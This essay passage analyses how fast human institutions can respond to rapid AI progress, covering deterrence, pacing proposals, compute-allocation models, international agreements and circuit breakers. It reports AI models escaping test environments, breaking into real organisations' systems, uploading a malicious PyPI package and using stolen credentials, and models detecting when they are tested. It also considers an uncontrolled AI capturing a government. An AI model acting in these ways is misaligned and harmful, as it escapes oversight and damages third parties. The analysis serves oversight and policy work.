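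Other writers want to make a rival's success less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The leader could also try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest discuss including respect for other countries' sovereignty in the rules an AI is trained to follow, but current training doesn't guarantee that it will follow them, and rivals would need some way to check.

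### Would rivals see a takeoff in time?

Sabotage can work only if rivals notice the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. MIRI analyst David Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. If so, a response that took a few months would come far too late.

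Detection may be the slowest step. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a foreign government can count chips and data centres far more easily than it can detect a better algorithm. The release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state could also mistakenly attack an ordinary cloud-computing service. If each side believes the other will strike on weak evidence, both have a reason to strike first.

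Even METR, with staff inside Anthropic, could only estimate a wide range for how much progress there had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether "red lines" for automated research would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the actual danger, and another expected verification to be "a nightmare". MIRI therefore prefers to limit what outsiders can see much earlier, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips, even though this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

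A rival that missed the takeoff might still notice its military results. Thousands of new interceptors or sensors spread across an ocean would be hard to hide, though Pimpale warns that an attacker might pass off weapons in orbit as civilian satellites. Winter-Levy points out that an improvement in how quickly AI analyses existing intelligence would be almost invisible. Rivals are therefore least likely to notice in advance the advantages that depend most on fast thinking.

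### Winning without a war

A faster side could try to avoid nuclear retaliation by becoming so rich that other states have to comply, but even a very large economic advantage may not be enough. Aschenbrenner thinks that AI and robots could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year for a decade while the other grows by 3%, the first ends up about ten times as large. The United States already has a larger advantage than that over Russia. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. Sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a similarly poor record against nuclear-armed states.

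Wealth would still bring great influence over countries without nuclear weapons, and it would pay for the factories that a military attempt would need. But this advantage may not last. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that countries that lose the initial race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they better withstand the accidents and disruptions it causes. Thinking speed matters little here, because growth depends on how quickly people or robots can build power stations, factories and more robots.

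Political capture is harder to deter, because a government being taken over from within has no foreign city to threaten with its missiles. This would be true of the company that Kokotajlo imagined taking over the US government through lobbying. An AI's ability to persuade might help with such a takeover. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people did. That is a high rate for a conversation, but politicians also have to answer to colleagues, donors and voters, who may all be hearing from other people's AIs.

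Speed helps here mainly in a crisis. During a disputed election or an attempted coup, a group whose AI can draft orders, answer rumours and contact thousands of officials within minutes has an advantage over a parliament that meets the next day. At other times people read, argue and vote at their usual pace, so extra copies of the AI are more useful than extra speed, since each copy can work on a different person. Capture may not require speed at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes scenarios in which people gradually hand economic and political functions to AI systems until they control little themselves.

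A ruler could use AI to secure power in the same gradual way. Aschenbrenner warns that obedient robot police and soldiers would remove the risk of a coup or popular revolt, which has limited every dictator so far. But someone would have to build those forces first, and until then human soldiers could still refuse to cooperate.

Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter. It would have no population to protect, though it would need data centres and electricity, which a nuclear war could destroy. It would have good reason to prefer political capture to war. If it captured a nuclear-armed government, it would control that government's weapons and would not need to find or destroy them.

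## How quickly do human institutions respond?

Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion, but they are little use against an AI that breaks into computer networks or wins over a government from within. Stopping such an AI depends on regulators, legislators, companies and software maintainers, who need time to notice a problem, agree on a fix and carry it out. In recent cases this has taken from about an hour to several years.

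Writers on technology law use the term *pacing problem* for the growing gap between fast technological change and the slower adaptation of laws and institutions. (It is unrelated to pacing in the sense of deliberately slowing AI down.)

### Why institutions are slow

An institution may not notice a change because it doesn't measure the right thing. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving the goods while people still pick and pack them. Everyone keeps their job, so employment statistics don't reflect the change in the work, though hours and wages may change too. Once officials notice, it may not be clear who should act. Labour ministries mostly deal with whole jobs rather than the tasks within them, and a competition authority that looks at one market at a time may miss a company whose AI models run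 the robots in ten different markets. Help for workers often arrives only after they have formally lost their jobs.

Liu treats the delay as over only when a government does something substantive, such as changing an enforceable obligation, opening a formal review or delivering money to the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count as a response.

Waiting for clearer evidence can make a technology harder to control. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma".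 Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act on AI too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

Faster progress makes both dilemmas worse. Suppose it takes two years to measure a model's effects on society properly. If developers release a new model every six months, the model studied will be four generations old when the study is finished, or twelve generations old if they release one every two months. Testing models before release could give an earlier warning, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so the tests may miss dangerous abilities.

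Some delays are deliberate. US federal agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, and people who object to the final version can challenge it in court. Consultation brings in facts that officials lack, and court challenges can correct mistakes and abuses of power. These delays also offer some protection against political capture, because an AI that has persuaded one minister still has to get past a parliament and the courts. An institution that abolished these delays would respond faster to an attack but would also be easier to take over.

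### From 18 days to seven years

| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | The rescue becomes law, 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
| White House AI accord | The president and six companies sign it, 29 September 2026 | Minimum standards fall due, 31 January 2027 | 4 months (planned) |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Scientists publish the virus's genome, 10 January 2020 | The UK authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 2 December 2020 | Just under 11 months |
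| EU AI Act | The European Commission proposes it, 21 April 2021 | It enters into force, 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, including its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | The same proposal | Those rules apply, 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months (planned) |

These times are only roughly comparable, because they are measured from different stages. The figures for the AI Act leave out the time the Commission took to notice a problem and draft a proposal. The bank rescue looks quickest partly because it is measured from such a late stage. Counting from March 2008, when another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly collapsed, the response took more than six months.

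Preparation helped the bank rescue move quickly. Treasury officials had drafted an emergency plan called "Break the Glass" in April 2008. Fear helped too. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, the Dow Jones index fell about 7% that day, and the House passed an amended version four days later. The Treasury's first draft was three pages and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, though Congress restored some review. The law also left a lot undecided. The Treasury planned to buy bad mortgage assets from the banks, but within two weeks it had decided to buy shares in the banks instead.

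The vaccine developers also had a head start from years of research on related coronaviruses. Moderna, which made another of the early vaccines, settled on its design within days of seeing the genome. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages of testing they normally run one after another, and regulators read the data as it came in. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the 11 months. The US regulator authorized the Pfizer vaccine three weeks after receiving the application, though Yudkowsky has blamed bureaucracy for most of the time it takes to release a vaccine. A faster mind could have saved only a few days of design work. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have given an answer sooner, but much of the wait was unavoidable.

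The White House accord was quick because it is voluntary and involves only six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor might well find something important, but no court can enforce the accord, so it would not count as a response by Liu's standard. Getting from signatures to standards took four months, and any of the companies can still abandon those standards, whereas the AI Act took years but is binding.

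The EU's AI Act shows how a slow law can fail to anticipate new risks. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, says that the European Commission proposed the Act 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it was unclear whether the Act applied.

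### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

In 2026, AI mostly outran institutions other than governments, such as the loose network of people who maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible security flaws in such software. According to the company's public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and this human review limits the pace. Maintainers then have to write fixes, and users have to install them. Luta Security, a firm that advises on handling such reports, notes that even when an AI supplies the fix, people have to check that it doesn't break something else.

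Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. Anthropic counts 629 fixes, including those that maintainers released without replying to its report, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*. Even by Anthropic's higher count, the backlog tripled in less than six months. The May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

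| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, maintainers each day received about 21 reports and fixed about three flaws. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived.

Some of the backlog isn't real, however. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published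 flaws credited to Anthropic. (Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and ends its analysis by promoting its own products.) So the reports have taken up a lot of maintainers' time but haven't caused a disaster. An attacker could still benefit, because one unfixed flaw may be enough and an attacker doesn't have to wait for a review.

Some institutions have adapted by restricting what they accept. Since 26 October, curl has taken reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public. Earlier, in October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a preprint server where scientists post papers before journals review them, stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. One reason its staff gave was that AI had made such papers quick and easy to write.

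### Replacing the world's encryption

In cryptography, the authorities have been better prepared. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can factor the large numbers it uses as keys. US federal standards ruled out 1,024-bit RSA keys for new digital signatures after 2013. In 2020, the largest such number anyone had publicly factored was only 829 bits long, so the rule came years before it was strictly needed.

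On 2 December 2026, US security agencies urged a much larger replacement. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The National Security Agency told the operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

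The warning came a few days after Anthropic published a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the company does not consider the method a practical attack but is somewhat less confident in those standards over the long run. The day after the warning, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it still trusted the standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, say it was unclear whether the agencies' warning referred to Anthropic's result.

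Deciding therefore took little time. It helped that the AI companies had told the government what they had found, and that Anthropic had also consulted outside cryptographers before publishing. Carrying out the decision will take years. By Matishak and Martin's account, a presidential order from June requires the most important federal systems to change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. (Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.)

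Even an early deadline for switching to stronger encryption is too late to protect some secrets. The National Security Agency says that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a spy intercepts a message in 2026 and can break its encryption in 2036, the sender's switch to better encryption in 2030 does not protect that message.

### Three months to notice a break-in

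AI companies can be slow to notice what their own models do. In some of Anthropic's security tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and several models broke into the computers of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

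| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own tests, finds suspicious cases and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations |

Once Anthropic looked, it found the problem in a day and stopped the tests in less than a day. But it took about three months to start looking, and did so only because another company had reported something similar. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The first search also missed some records. After those turned up in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in from January, more than six months earlier.

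Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person watching to have stepped in, so the models' speed does not explain these months of delay. Anthropic says that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. Few human institutions could respond that quickly, but 15 computers had already installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from that computer to get further into the company's systems.

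To search for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A person checking one record a minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to review those 9.2 million. Companies that generate records on this scale cannot rely on people alone to read them, though an AI reviewer may also make mistakes.

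### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine institutions having to cope with the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

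If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, nothing important would change, because history would just run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology develops as it really did but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They think this is closer to what AI would do, because AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up people's discussions, learning or election calendars.

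With the same tenfold speed-up, technology would advance as much during the 18 days of the bank rescue as it previously did in six months. It would advance by nine years' worth during the development of the Covid-19 vaccine, and by 33 years' worth between the proposal of the AI Act and its entry into force. That is as if the Commission had proposed the law in 1991, when the first website went public, and it had come into force in 2024.

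The comparison exaggerates in places. Soviet ships would still have needed weeks to carry missiles to Cuba, so faster scientific work alone could not have shortened the real crisis to 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some fields would speed up much less than others, and they expect AI advisers to help people make better decisions. Governments around the world also acted quickly in 2008 and 2020, but each emergency took up much of their attention. If AI brought ten times as much change, crises that now come once a decade might come every year, and officials could not set aside their other work each time.

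### Lack of will or outdated tools?

Much of the delay may come from politicians' unwillingness to act rather than from the speed of technology. Parekh reports that in April 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models. They drafted it on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Five months later, the bill was on hold along with dozens of others. Another representative proposed a compulsory off switch for AI after the Hugging Face break-in, but too few colleagues were interested. President Trump had called the safety risks a "hoax" and said that regulation would let China get ahead. Congress had warnings and proposed laws in these cases, and more time would not help if the majority doesn't want to act.

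The White House accord suggests that political will can also change quickly. Trump signed it within weeks of dismissing the risks, though its terms for the companies were much less demanding than those of the bills in Congress.

Understaffing and outdated tools explain other delays. Parekh says that the European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 staff, and that its scientific panel on the most advanced models was appointed only in June 2026, almost two years after the AI Act came into force. Statistics that count jobs but not tasks are an example of outdated tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly difficult for officials to use advanced AI. Money and effort could reduce these problems, so institutions could respond faster than they do today.

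Neither explanation fits every case. Open-source maintainers want to fix serious flaws, and many have good tools, but they still have to read thousands of reports. Speed also affects political will. Parekh describes governments that hesitate to regulate because they fear falling behind in the race, and that fear is likely to grow as the race gets faster.

Politicians are often willing to act only after harm becomes visible. Legislators changed their minds about the bank rescue within days because they could see share prices fall after the first vote. An AI that hid its effects would not prompt such a quick response.

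## How could human oversight keep pace?

A regulator that needs 180 days to respond is too late if the harm becomes irreversible after 120. It could still be in time if AI developed more slowly, if officials had agreed on a remedy beforehand, or if they used AI to do their own work faster. This table compares the options using invented but plausible savings, in days:

| | Notice | Decide | Carry out | Total | Time available |
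|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 60 | 90 | 180 | 120 |
| AI improves half as fast | 30 | 60 | 90 | 180 | 240 |
| Remedy agreed in advance | 30 | 1 | 90 | 121 | 120 |
| Remedy agreed and rehearsed | 30 | 1 | 30 | 61 | 120 |
| AI does most of the monitoring, analysis and drafting | 3 | 20 | 80 | 103 | 120 |

Agreeing on a remedy in advance saves 59 days, but the remedy is still completed one day after the deadline because carrying it out takes as long as before.

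### Slowing AI down

Slowing AI development gives all institutions more time to act. The idea gained a lot of support inside the industry in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed the request.

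Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. He now thinks that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with independent evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators could also notice problems sooner, because they wouldn't have to wait for the company to report them.

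In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain if they applied to every small improvement from January 2027. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. Delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

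These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest the proposed wait would help only institutions that are already nearly fast enough. Anthropic took about three months just to notice that its models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Setting such limits would require some way to measure capability.

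The proposed yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a sample, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If the sample has *N* tokens and these probabilities are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) ÷ *N*, and perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

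Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

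OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress between them. Pretraining has since improved a great deal, so the same limit would have stopped GPT-6.2.

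It is also hard to compare different companies' models by perplexity, because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in sixteen. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens, its perplexity is 4, though it predicts the word no better. Measuring the loss per character would solve this, but developers would still need to agree on a large sample of text that none of their models had seen.

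Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed combining it with other measurements. A bigger gap is that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Without such methods, neither a company nor an auditor can clearly show whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

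### Dividing a company's computers

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it for safety research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice as a division of a company's computing power. If *i* is the share that serves customers, *x* the share for capability research and *s* the share for safety research, then

*i* + *x* + *s* = 1.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which capability research produces stronger and more dangerous models, while safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Most of the scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, half the computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety research. Going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything then takes 18 months, with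 a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way.

Waiting helps because computing power keeps growing. In the scenario, it doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late has four times as much. It can follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the three-eighths this frees up for safety research without taking any from customers.

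Adding computing power to safety research has diminishing returns, though. In the scenario, using all of it for safety instead of 5% makes safety research only 2.7 times as fast. The danger of a given model then halves every 2.9 months instead of every eight. To keep the risk from the final model under a ceiling of about 1% a month, the company would need nearly six halvings, or about 17 months of safety research alone. Gan allows 30 months in total, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if development stopped. Both promises are therefore possible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

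One of Gan's schedules reduces the risk from 75% to 8%. Customers would get no service for the first two years, but would lose only 13% of the total value over five years, because most of the value comes later. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the 8% is not a forecast. The model is more useful for comparing rules, because some are much easier to enforce than others:

| Rule | What the company must do | What a regulator must be able to check |
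|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and published safety research, such as 70% and 25% | What each share is really used for |
| Pause, customers only | Use all computing power to serve customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Move computing power from capability to safety research | That the safety research is genuine |
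| Lag on research models | Use only models from, say, nine months ago for capability research | Which models the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move some computing power from customers to safety research | What each share is really used for |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the risk of catastrophe below, say, 1% a month | The risk itself |

Amodei's waiting period is a short version of the lag. A risk ceiling most directly targets what people care about, but it requires a kind of measurement that Cotra says nobody can make yet.

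### Will companies slow down?

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing companies go through a takeoff in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint benefit, the same takeoff would take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. Each company races because it bears only part of the risk its speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of being more likely to finish first. If one company slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way.

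Half-measures achieve little in the model. If every company halved its share of computing power for capability research, the takeoff would last 22 months instead of 18, because available computing power keeps growing. Requiring each company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would only reduce the risk to 53.6%. The White House accord, which covers audits but not speed, wouldn't slow the race.

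Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how fierce the competition must be to make them do so. The model therefore shows what follows if competition is that fierce, but it isn't evidence that real competition is. Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

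Amodei believes that good practices can also spread through competition. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence also encourages others to race, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. Recruits may persuade a company to publish more safety tests, but they probably won't persuade it to give up its lead.

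### Will states slow down?

A common rule for American companies would still leave China free to continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that, in a two-country model, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and these run out as it catches up. Even so, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up the whole lead.

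A domestic rule can even increase the danger. In Gan's model, a risk ceiling or a lag on research models slows the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. If the follower keeps racing, it may catch up at that point, which raises the global risk. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly. Amodei says the United States can also slow China down, for example by restricting its access to chips. Kokotajlo adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because so much Chinese progress builds on American work.

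Lifland thinks many years of delay are needed, far more than the American lead could provide, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, part of its *AI 2040* scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The plan depends on openness about research, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Everyone could see almost anything that any AI researcher can see, and could run the same experiments. If one side disliked what the other was doing, the two could discuss a ban.

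Neither side would have to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both could inspect. Only a few companies can design such chips, which makes the supply easier to control. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

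But Gan argues that such an agreement becomes harder to maintain over time. The two countries stop improving their AI but keep building computers, so a country that secretly resumes research can progress faster than it could have at the start. Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power and so doubles every year. Research that would take 12 months if started at the beginning of the pause would take seven if started a year later, and less than four if started two years later. The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks more slowly because extra computers don't help it copy the leader's ideas, but it still falls from 12 months to 5.74 (about 175 days) after two years. A government that needs 180 days to respond would therefore be in time at the start of the pause but too late two years into it.

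With less time to respond, each side has to watch the other more closely, which costs more. Once monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement, it no longer has a reason to stay in. In Gan's example, this happens when the time to catch up falls below 6.89 months:

| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do safety research and verify each other's | 25.5 months |
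| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The pause in *Plan A* lasts 60 months. Gan's figures depend on assumed national benefits and costs, so 18.9 months is not a prediction, but the basic problem doesn't depend on those numbers. Kokotajlo shares this concern, and says the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power if an agreement collapsed. *Plan A* would therefore arrange for the data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if it broke down. That would remove the advantage of waiting to cheat, provided each side believed the other would go through with it.

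Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like *Plan A* a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. An agreement could also fail if officials explained away the warnings, even if all its equipment worked perfectly.

### Deciding in advance

Stock exchanges already deal with machines that act faster than people can follow, partly by writing rules in advance for when to pause trading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A fund had programmed a computer to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion without regard to price, and automated traders were soon passing the contracts back and forth. At 2:45 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in these futures for five seconds, before anyone had time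 to discuss whether to stop. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Individual shares had no such protection. Some traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. After the crash of 1987, the United States had introduced market-wide *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a large fall, but prices in 2010 did not fall far enough to trigger them. Within weeks, regulators approved a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this with price limits that move with the market. They also lowered the market-wide threshold, so trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, which happened on four days in March 2020.

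A circuit breaker makes all three stages of the response almost instant. It suits markets because a share price is public and exact, and a mistaken pause does little harm. There is no comparable measure for AI, and METR's estimates for Anthropic were too uncertain to trigger an automatic halt.

A badly chosen threshold can also make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Traders apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. The rule shut the market twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended the rule. An AI developer that expected a halt might likewise rush to finish a training run before it.

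Circuit breakers work despite competition between exchanges because every US exchange has to apply them. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had its own system for slowing trade in volatile shares, but trading continued on other exchanges. Similarly, if only one AI company pauses, its competitors can continue.

Officials can settle most details of an emergency response in advance, even when no single number can trigger it. RAND proposed emergency plans for AI in September 2026. A useful plan would establish who may order a company to stop training a model or disconnect a data centre, what evidence they need, and how hospitals and other essential services would keep running. Such a plan can save time even if officials later change the remedy, as happened with the US Treasury's "Break the Glass" plan in 2008.

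Some of these powers need new laws. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the release of a dangerous model and its developer's internal use of it, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees, but expects the decisions to be contested because the science of measuring these risks is undeveloped. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could save days of searching for the right person to call.

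An emergency plan puts a country at little disadvantage until it is used, so competition is less of an obstacle to preparing one than to slowing AI development. But a government that uses the plan to shut down its leading AI company may give a rival the lead, so officials will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Regular exercises would let them practise the decision and find gaps in the plan, but wouldn't remove that temptation.

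### Requiring human approval

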